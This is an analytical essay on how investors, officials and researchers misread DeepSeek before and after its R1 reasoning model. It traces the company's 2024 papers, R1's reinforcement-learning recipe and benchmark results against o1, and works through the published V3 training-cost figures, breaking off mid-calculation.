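# How Outside Observers Misread DeepSeek Before and After the Release of R1

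## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and what surprised people

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and still runs it, with money from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he co-founded in 2015. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. On many tests R1 came close to o1, the American company OpenAI's reasoning model, and anyone could download R1 for free. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in one day, and officials and rival laboratories said the release had surprised them.

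The surprise seems odd at first, because DeepSeek had already published most of R1's methods, along with the $5.576 million training-cost figure that became famous in the last week of January. The outside observers who misjudged the company were investors, officials, rivals and researchers who had to assess its progress without access to its internal information. Some misread what was public, while others were guessing at things DeepSeek had never published.

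### From V2 to the market fall

High-Flyer used deep learning to trade and ran its own data centres. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that business gave DeepSeek computing infrastructure and skilled engineers from the start. It also gave Liang some freedom from commercial pressure. In July 2024, he told the Chinese outlet Waves that his country's technology industry had "only emphasized making money and ignored innovation" (Fortune, 2025).

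DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), written at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, points out that the models are not open source, because DeepSeek has not released its training data.

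V2, released in May 2024, was also a mixture of experts. In this design, a small component called the router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of many separate blocks of parameters and leaves the rest idle. The model can therefore have many parameters but do little arithmetic for each token. V2 was the strongest open-weight model of its kind at the time, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a technical paper on merging DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek charged so little for access to its models that it set off a price war in China.

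On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online, claimed results at the level of o1-preview (an earlier and weaker version of o1) on two mathematics benchmarks, and promised open models "soon". V3, a general-purpose model, followed in late December with a long technical report. DeepSeek released R1 itself on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets others build products on it. By 27 January DeepSeek's phone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and technology shares fell that same day.

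### Operations, hours and chips

Much of the later argument depended on quantities that sound alike. The computation used to train a language model is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the main part of V3's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers pay for chips and time, so DeepSeek reported its costs in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip in use for one hour.

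The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how training time converts to GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China. The H800 matches the arithmetic speed of the leading H100 but has slower links between chips. The cluster took 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens of text, or about 180,000 GPU-hours (2,048 chips × 3.7 days × 24 hours).

A figure like that covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Research compute also includes all the experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its cost figure left out earlier research and the trial runs in which it compared designs. A developer's chip stock is every AI chip the company owns or can use, including those not used for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so it had access to at least that many, but it may have had more.

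### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

R1 has the same architecture as V3 but received additional training. Both models have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. The router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek built it from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The researchers skipped the usual step of training the model on worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They used tasks with answers that a program could check. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise,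 and code had to pass a set of hidden tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, came from DeepSeek's own earlier work. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

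Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why V3 mattered so much to R1. As Epoch AI explains, reinforcement learning works far better on a base model that is already good enough to earn some rewards.

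In the results that Mercer and colleagues took from the January 2025 version of the paper, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. A later revision of the paper gives 77.9% for single attempts. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning. Its output was also hard to read and mixed languages.

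Outsiders could try the recipe, and on 25 January a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a small-scale version. Using only 8,000 mathematics problems and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, the group raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME from 16.7% to 33.3%. By September 2025, a researcher interviewed for *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) thought the evidence "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance.

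To make R1, a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of worked solutions in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. It returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning samples from the model of stage 2 and the rest general work such as writing and translation.
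4. It ran reinforcement learning again, on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks.

Guo and colleagues tested R1 after each of its four training stages. Its AIME scores were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. R1-Zero therefore already had nearly all of R1's skill at competition mathematics, and the extra stages mostly improved readability and general usefulness.

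### R1 beside o1

The paper lists scores for both R1 and the 17 December 2024 version of o1 in 11 rows. That version of o1 was less than five weeks old when R1 came out. All the scores are percentages except the Codeforces percentile and rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning over documents | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
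| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces, percentile | Competition programming | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Codeforces, rating | Competition programming | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Practical software engineering | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical software engineering | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
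| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 |

Epoch AI counts o1 ahead of R1 on 6 of the 11 benchmarks. Two of those six measure the same Codeforces programming contests on different scales, so if Codeforces is counted once, each model leads on five. Most of the gaps are small, and the two widest, on SimpleQA and Aider-Polyglot, favour o1.

DeepSeek took its o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports instead of testing the model itself, because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish the scores that make their own models look good. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, in the ranking that corrects for style. But R1 could not use tools such as a search engine, and DeepSeek conceded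 that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering.

R1 and o1 differed much more in price than in scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 (DeepSeek, 2025), while OpenAI's product page for o1 lists $60, about 27 times as much. These prices are a poor guide to what either company spent. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost.

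### Four questions that ran together

R1 surprised different people for different reasons. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, stressed OpenAI's loss of position, writing that o1 had "stood alone as the only reasoning model on the market" (quoted in Gruber 2025). CSIS judged DeepSeek's performance and cost to be in line with long-standing trends, and thought the only real surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. Some commentators found the results so hard to believe that they took them for propaganda. CSIS flatly rejected this because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results.

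In the public debate, people combined these reactions. Even specialists writing in a hurry could do so. Mercer and colleagues, for example, open their abstract with a sentence that joins R1's low cost, its parity with OpenAI's models and the American ban on chip exports. It helps to separate four questions, because they require different evidence.

How capable was R1? Anyone could test this, since the weights were public from the first day.

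The well-known $5.576 million was DeepSeek's figure for the cost of V3's final training run. As of January 2025, the company had given no figure for the cost of turning V3 into R1. Epoch AI found that public discussion frequently confused the two costs.

DeepSeek's papers described the cluster used for one training run. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 60,000 chips in total, according to CSIS, including 50,000 from the same Nvidia generation as the H800.

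To judge how fast DeepSeek was catching up, an observer has to compare similar models by date, because one good model is not enough evidence. Epoch AI compared V3 with the base models of the leading American laboratories and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind.

Treating the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another can be badly misleading. Someone who mistakes the cost of a training run for a company's whole budget will conclude that six million dollars is enough to build a frontier laboratory. The same confusion leads people who hear that DeepSeek has tens of thousands of chips to decide that it must have lied about its run, when a company can own that many and train a model on 2,048 of them. The sections below take the questions in turn, and then trace how the information reached markets and governments.

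### Plain signs, or plain in hindsight

Some observers hold that the signs were there before R1's release. The trade publication SiliconANGLE covered the R1 preview on the day it appeared, in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek’s newest model surpasses OpenAI’s o1 in ‘reasoning’ tasks* (2024). A month before R1's release, DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that it had used a model of the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. *Deepseek*, a profile in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch", and ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed that profile on 31 December. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually over 2024. On this view, Wall Street reacted late to old news. Stratechery described DeepSeek as a big story in technology "since the holidays" that the mainstream took up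 only in the last week of January.

The opposing view is that these items look like signs only to people who know what happened next. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that the company rarely came up even in China's AI community before December 2024. One forum poster who wrote about the November preview followed the field closely enough to have a view on which developers game their benchmarks, but did not really know DeepSeek and had assumed Chinese developers were at least a year behind (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*). Mercer and colleagues traced V3's design through earlier papers and found no sudden breakthrough, but noted in brackets that they were looking back "with 20/20 hindsight!"

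Observers also had reason to discount the early reports. SiliconANGLE's headline and ChinaTalk's profile both said DeepSeek's model beat o1, but DeepSeek had claimed only to match the weaker o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. Other Chinese companies were also developing reasoning models. Moonshot AI released one with similar claims on the same day as R1, and iFlytek had launched one five days before. CSIS argues more generally that the pace of AI progress is easier to forecast than which company will deliver it.

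The two camps disagree partly about what someone should have foreseen. Evidence that some laboratory would soon match o1 at a lower price was far easier to find than evidence that DeepSeek would do it in January. The camps also have different people in mind, since a researcher who read the V3 report in December knew more about DeepSeek than a fund manager who first heard the name on 26 January. Judging the dispute fairly means setting the outcome aside and considering what a competent reader could have concluded from each document on the day it came out, beginning with DeepSeek's own papers.

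## What DeepSeek had published before R1

The public record on DeepSeek begins with *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview in which the Chinese outlet Waves asked Liang Wenfeng why a hedge fund wanted to build large AI models. He replied that the models were "not directly related to quants or finance", so he had created a separate company for them. This was his first public interview in more than ten years of business. He gave only one more before R1, again to Waves, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story reprinted by Fidelity. Anyone judging the company in 2024 therefore had to rely mostly on its models and papers.

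### January 2024: many small experts

DeepSeek's first models looked ordinary. Johnny Lee, who keeps a timeline of language models on his personal website, describes the general-purpose models of January 2024 as very similar to Meta's Llama 2. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2024), published the same month, presented open programming models with up to 33 billion parameters and reported that they beat GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then more than a year old.

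A third paper from that month, *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), introduced a new way for a mixture of experts to divide its work. In a typical design of the time, the router might choose 2 experts out of 16 for each token, which allows 120 possible pairs. With so few experts, each one has to cover many unrelated subjects. Dai and colleagues split every expert into four smaller ones and had the router choose 8 out of 64. This takes the same amount of arithmetic but raises the number of possible combinations to more than 4.4 billion, so each expert can specialise.

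DeepSeek also set aside a few shared experts that process every token. These hold common knowledge that the other experts would otherwise each have to learn. V3 and R1 use the same design at a larger size.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the same 2 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The two performed about equally well, but the new model needed only about 40% of the computation. This comparison is strong evidence because both models were trained on the same data. In an early trial at 145 billion parameters, the design roughly matched DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter dense model with 28.5% of the computation. DeepSeek also plotted the 16-billion-parameter model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, where it scored well above other models with similar numbers of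 active parameters.

A careful reader could have concluded in January 2024 that DeepSeek knew how to train a model with perhaps a third of the usual computation, if the early large-scale result held up. Dai and colleagues also reported running their experiments on clusters of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and H800s, so DeepSeek already had access to some H800s, though they did not say how many.

### February 2024: reinforcement learning without a critic

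DeepSeek published R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), eleven months before it released R1. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, then improved it with GRPO.

The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, called the critic, alongside the first. The critic predicts how much reward an answer is likely to earn, and training strengthens answers that do better than predicted. The critic is usually about as large as the first model, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues removed the critic and replaced its prediction with the average reward of a group of answers sampled for each question. They calculated each answer's advantage with the same formula that DeepSeek later used for R1.

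The 2024 experiment used groups of 64 answers and drew its questions from a pool of about 144,000. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

Other parts of the paper gave readers reason to expect a different method from the one used for R1. Shao and colleagues took their rewards from a trained reward model, whereas DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero with simple rules. They also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for all the steps from that token onwards. This worked better than rewarding only the final answer, the approach DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero.

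Shao and colleagues then asked what reinforcement learning had changed. They used two measures: Pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of K attempts is right, and Maj@K, which requires the most common answer to be right. Training raised Maj@K but not Pass@K, so the model had become more reliable at giving answers it could already find, without solving more kinds of problem. They doubted that the gain came from "the enhancement of fundamental capabilities" and suspected that their narrow set of questions and simple sampling were part of the reason Pass@K had not risen.

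A reader in February 2024 could have learned that DeepSeek had a way to do reinforcement learning with relatively little compute and was closely studying the method's limits, but would have had good reason to doubt that it could produce a model like o1.

The paper's first three authors were students from Tsinghua and Peking universities who did the work as interns, which hints at how DeepSeek recruited. One of them, Qihao Zhu, was first author of another DeepSeek paper four months later.

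### May 2024: V2 and the price war

DeepSeek released V2 in the first half of May 2024. Lee's timeline gives 7 May, and Clark (2024) described the model in detail in *Import AI 372* on 13 May. Later writers sometimes misdate the release. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview, for example, puts it in June.

V2 had 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens with a cluster of H800s. V2 combined the mixture-of-experts design from January with multi-head latent attention, a new method that reduces the memory needed to run the model.

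When a language model writes a token, it looks back at all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token in every layer, called keys and values. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and it limits how many users a chip can serve at once. In ordinary attention, the number of stored values per token in each layer is:

2 × number of attention heads × size of each head

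DeepSeek's method compresses the information about a token into a short list of numbers called the latent vector. The model stores only this vector and a small extra key that records the token's position, and it recovers the full keys and values from the latent vector when it needs them. As an invented example, a layer with 100 heads of size 100 would ordinarily store 20,000 numbers per token, but with a latent vector of 500 numbers and a position key of 50, it would store 550.

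According to Lee, DeepSeek claimed that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller when other memory savings were included. At that rate, the same memory holds about fifteen times as many tokens. The saving became more valuable with R1 because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

That July, Liang said of the price war that V2 had set off, "We never intended to be a disruptor; it just happened by accident," in MR Online's translation of his second interview with Waves. Someone who had read about the cache could see an engineering reason for V2's low price, but outsiders could not check DeepSeek's costs, so they could not rule out that High-Flyer was subsidising the price.

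Some specialists noticed at once. On 7 May, *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article for paying subscribers, listed DeepSeek in its subtitle beside Meta, Google and Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of "DeepSeek's great new model" in the title of a newsletter issue and called latent attention "a notable innovation" that made the model "way cheaper" to run. So at least one leader of a rival American lab knew of DeepSeek and one of its main technical ideas eight months before R1. The Financial Times published an article on the company in June.

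### June to August 2024: code, an interview and a cluster

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, June 2024) describes a model made by training a partly trained version of V2 on another 6 trillion tokens, mostly code and mathematics. The model scored 90.2% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and 75.7% on MATH, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6%. The researchers reported that it was also the first open model to score above 10% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems.

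The paper's section on reinforcement learning is more useful for judging what people could have foreseen. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO with about 40,000 prompts, and each programming prompt came with test cases. They decided against giving a reward of 1 to code that passed its tests and 0 to code that failed, because some problems had too few tests to catch every mistake. Instead they trained a reward model on the test results, and it worked clearly better than the raw results on their in-house problems. Seven months later DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the kind of raw, rule-based reward that Zhu and colleagues had rejected.

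The model's release prompted a long forum post, *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), which described "code generation and general verifiable reasoning" as the most significant parts of open-source AI. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems of this kind, whose answers a program can check. The post also called the subject "a very niche technical discussion", which suggests that few people were following it.

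In July Lily Yu published the second Waves interview. She called DeepSeek "the most discreet" of China's seven large-model start-ups. The interview covered the price war, the company's commitment to open models, and Liang's practice of hiring young researchers trained in China when other laboratories were spending heavily to attract people back from abroad. The interview was in Chinese, and ChinaTalk published an annotated English translation only at the end of the year, after the R1 preview had given English-speaking readers a reason to want it.

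*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), published in August, revealed the most about DeepSeek's hardware. It described a cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had built in 2021, two years before Liang founded DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek had since used to train its language models. Instead of buying Nvidia's complete machines, the researchers had chosen a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers. Each chip had about 83% of the performance of a chip in Nvidia's machines on matrix multiplication. The researchers also simplified the network, from 1,320 switches to 122, and together these choices cut the total cost roughly in half. "Several dozen" in-house developers wrote the software that made up for the weaker hardware.

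A reader of the paper in August could have worked out from these numbers that DeepSeek had enough computing power to train a model of V3's class, even without counting any H800s. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion operations per second on each chip, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ for all 10,000. At a third of that speed, the cluster would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the main part of V3's training. The real figure would be lower if other projects were using some of the chips.

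The paper ended with DeepSeek's plans for its next cluster, to be designed specifically for large mixture-of-experts models. The design under consideration had a network that could support up to 32,768 chips. The plans showed the direction the company expected to take, but not that it had bought that many chips.

### November 2024: the R1-Lite preview

OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September. Ten weeks later DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and published a chart in which its AIME score rose steadily as it spent longer thinking. OpenAI had shown the same pattern for o1. The chart suggested that DeepSeek had reproduced the central property of a reasoning model, since a model that merely imitated the style of long reasoning would gain little from reasoning for longer.

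DeepSeek withheld almost everything else. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that it had published no model card, detailed benchmarks or account of the training. People could still send the model 50 free messages a day and read its full reasoning, which OpenAI did not show for o1. *Reasoning Revealed*, a notice from the education company DeepLearning.AI, introduced DeepSeek as "an up-and-coming Hangzhou AI lab".

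On the day of the release, users discussed the model in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*. One spent the day testing it and found it "exactly on the same level" as o1-preview in high-school competition mathematics, but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. This one independent test supported both the claim about mathematics and the suspicion that the model was narrow. The same user noted that OpenAI gave its paying subscribers only 30 o1-preview messages a week, and guessed that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run its model.

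Another tester saw Chinese words in 10–20% of the model's English reasoning. This looks like an early sign of the language mixing that DeepSeek later described in R1-Zero, but it was weak evidence at the time, because other users reported that o1-preview did the same.

The participants disagreed about how surprised to be. The person who wrote the opening post had thought Chinese developers were at least a year behind. One reply called DeepSeek "the best Chinese DL [deep learning] research group now" and said it had been for at least a year. A third commenter saw nothing unusual, because OpenAI's method apparently dated from the summer of 2023 and o1-preview was already weaker than the full o1, so the new model fitted the common estimate that Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months behind. This commenter proposed that observers expect a partial Chinese replication six to twelve months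 after each new Western result, and start looking for it then.

By that rule, a Chinese model close to o1-preview was due between March and September 2025. DeepSeek was well ahead of that schedule counting from OpenAI's announcement, but behind it counting from the internal discovery in 2023. Only the announcement date was firmly public, so the commenter's calm judgement depended on press reports about OpenAI's secret work.

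Someone else in the thread asked why Anthropic and Google had not released anything similar, since researchers had been publishing papers on this kind of training for a year. The question suggests that some readers already thought any strong laboratory could make the method work.

### December 2024: V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* combined most of the earlier work. Its table of training costs attracted the most attention a month later, but most of the report explains how DeepSeek trained the model so efficiently on 2,048 H800 GPUs.

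The first saving came from using fewer bits for each number. Most developers trained in a 16-bit format, while DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in FP8, which uses 8 bits and in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range, so if one value in a large block is unusually big, scaling the whole block to fit it pushes the small values towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups instead, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier could distort only the values in its own group.

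The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long lists of FP8 products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. The researchers said nobody had previously shown that FP8 training worked on a very large model.

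A second problem was communication. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. In V3 this took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that did one after the other would spend about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches of data moving through the model in opposite directions, so that the chips can compute on one batch while sending data for the other. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers, because links inside a server were about three times as fast as links between servers. These methods reduced the effect of the H800's main handicap, its slower connections. A reader who knew why Nvidia had made the H800 could have concluded that good software had recovered some of the performance that the export rules were meant to take away.

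The third technique addressed the router's tendency to overuse a few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. In V3, DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, an adjustable number added to the expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After every training step, the system lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weight given to a chosen expert's output still depends on its original score. In a trial, a 229-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% on GSM8K with this method and 70.7% with the usual penalty, though its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was about one point lower with the new method.

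But the pages on what DeepSeek did after the main training were the most useful for foreseeing R1. DeepSeek now used rule-based rewards wherever it could for mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and described these rewards as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This was a clear change from June, when Zhu and colleagues had preferred a trained reward model even for code. DeepSeek kept trained reward models for questions that rules could not settle.

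The report also showed that DeepSeek was already using an internal R1 model to help train its other models. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained its older V2.5 model on examples produced with R1's help, which raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled the average length of its answers. The company also trained V3 on examples of this kind, and V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

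By the end of December, a reader of the papers could find a strong base model, the GRPO algorithm, a preference for rewards that a program can check, and evidence that an R1 model existed and could teach other models. But DeepSeek had not said that it could train V3-Base directly by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, singles out this step as what distinguished R1-Zero. The survey also notes that trained reward models returned in R1's last stage, so the June paper was not entirely misleading.

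### Whether anything marked DeepSeek out

These signs may be obvious only in hindsight, since for most of 2024 DeepSeek's publications did not clearly stand out from those of other Chinese laboratories.

In Shao and colleagues' February comparison, DeepSeek's model scored 51.7% on MATH, just ahead of two Chinese competitors, Baichuan-3 at 49.2% and GLM-4 at 47.9%. DeepSeek was also not the only Chinese company with a large cluster. An and colleagues mentioned that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had built one with more than 10,000 chips, and that Alibaba had designed its own network for training on H800s. Both companies had published papers about these systems.

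Alibaba's Qwen models are the best test, because DeepSeek compared one of them with its own models. The table gives some of the scores from the V3 report, all in percent except for Codeforces, which is a percentile.

| | V2 (May) | V2.5 (September) | Qwen2.5-72B | V3 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 21 billion | 21 billion | 72 billion | 37 billion |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
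| GPQA Diamond, science | 35.3 | 41.3 | 49.0 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 4.6 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 56.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces, programming | 17.5 | 35.6 | 24.8 | 51.6 |
| Aider-Edit, programming | 60.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 79.7 |

Qwen2.5 beat V2.5 on 15 of the 22 tests in the full comparison, including all three in mathematics. DeepSeek had no reason to favor a competitor, so the result is believable. Someone choosing China's most promising laboratory by benchmark scores in the autumn of 2024 could reasonably have picked Alibaba. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's translation of the interview wrote, "Deepseek isn't alone though," and added that Qwen was also quite good.

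The first row of the table favours DeepSeek. V2.5 came fairly close to Qwen2.5 with less than a third of the active parameters, and it did better on several programming tests. DeepSeek's AIME score also rose from 4.6% to 39.2% in under eight months, although part of the last jump came from R1 itself. In its papers, each new model used methods that the company had already tested and explained. An observer who cared about efficiency had reason to rank DeepSeek first even in May.

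However, a laboratory can be excellent at cutting costs and still fail to reproduce o1's reasoning. The 2024 papers gave mixed evidence on whether DeepSeek could do it. DeepSeekMath can be cited as a sign of R1, but it also reported that reinforcement learning had not let the model solve new problems.

The hindsight objection is therefore strong for the period before 20 November 2024, because the record until then justified only putting DeepSeek on a short list of capable Chinese laboratories that also included Alibaba. After that date the objection is much weaker. DeepSeek had put a working reasoning model online, users had confirmed its strength in mathematics, and the company had promised to release open models. The V3 report then showed that it had a far better base model to build on. Readers already knew which company might release an open reasoning model, and had to guess only whether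 DeepSeek would keep its promise and how good the full model would be.

By then some people were changing their minds in public. Another reader at ChinaTalk, who had predicted in an interview there in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, reviewed the reasons for that forecast and what had changed since. SemiAnalysis had less to revise. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, four days after the market fell, that they had "been talking about DeepSeek for months" and that the "obsessive hype" was new but the company was not.

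### What the record left out

DeepSeek's publications left out several important facts. The company never disclosed how many chips it had in total. Adding the 10,000 A100s in the August paper to the 2,048 H800s in the December one gives a minimum of about 12,000, assuming the older chips were still in use. The November forum thread already included a claim that the company had over 50,000 chips of Nvidia's newer generation, but no document supported it.

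The papers also contained little about data. DeepSeek gave the number of training tokens for each model and, in some cases, the proportions of code and mathematics, but outsiders could not inspect the data or repeat the training exactly. DeepSeek did not report how many experiments had failed. For R1-Lite, it did not disclose the model's size, base model or training cost.

Nobody outside DeepSeek could tell when it had first reached R1's results. The V3 report proves that some R1 model existed before DeepSeek finished V3 in December. That model could have been related to the November preview, or it could have been an early version of the January model, since V3 and R1 were both built from V3-Base, which was ready before either. The published papers are consistent with DeepSeek having R1's results weeks before publishing them, in which case outsiders' view of the company in January was out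 of date, or only days before, in which case it was nearly current.

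## How the training cost could be checked from published numbers

DeepSeek never released its accounts, but by the end of December 2024 it had published enough for outsiders to check the cost of training V3. They could add up the chip time, separately calculate how much computation V3 had needed, and see whether the chip time was sufficient. A similar calculation gave a usable estimate for R1 in January 2025, eight months before DeepSeek released its own figure. Outsiders could not calculate the cost of the research behind the two models.

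### From tokens to dollars

The $5.576 million comes from a short table near the front of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took 180,000 H800 hours:

14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

The main training works out to about 1,300 hours on each of 2,048 chips, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 chip-hours extending the length of text the model could handle to 128,000 tokens, and 5,000 chip-hours on post-training, which turned the model into an assistant.

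2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek stated that its price of $2 to rent one H800 for an hour was an assumption. The total therefore estimates the market value of the chip time and does not record what DeepSeek paid. Other prices are just as defensible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put V3 anywhere from $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The number of GPU-hours is firmer than the price and is the figure worth checking.

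### Counting the arithmetic

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. For V3's main training this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Outsiders could check the parameter counts because DeepSeek had released the model, and Epoch AI did so using the model's configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Multiplying these together gives about 654 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek reported. Of the 37 billion parameters used for each token, about 20 billion are in the 8 experts chosen for that token, and the rest are in parts of the model that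 every token uses.

The next step is to ask how hard the chips were working. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. Dividing the operations by the chip time (2,664,000 hours of 3,600 seconds) shows that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, with a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

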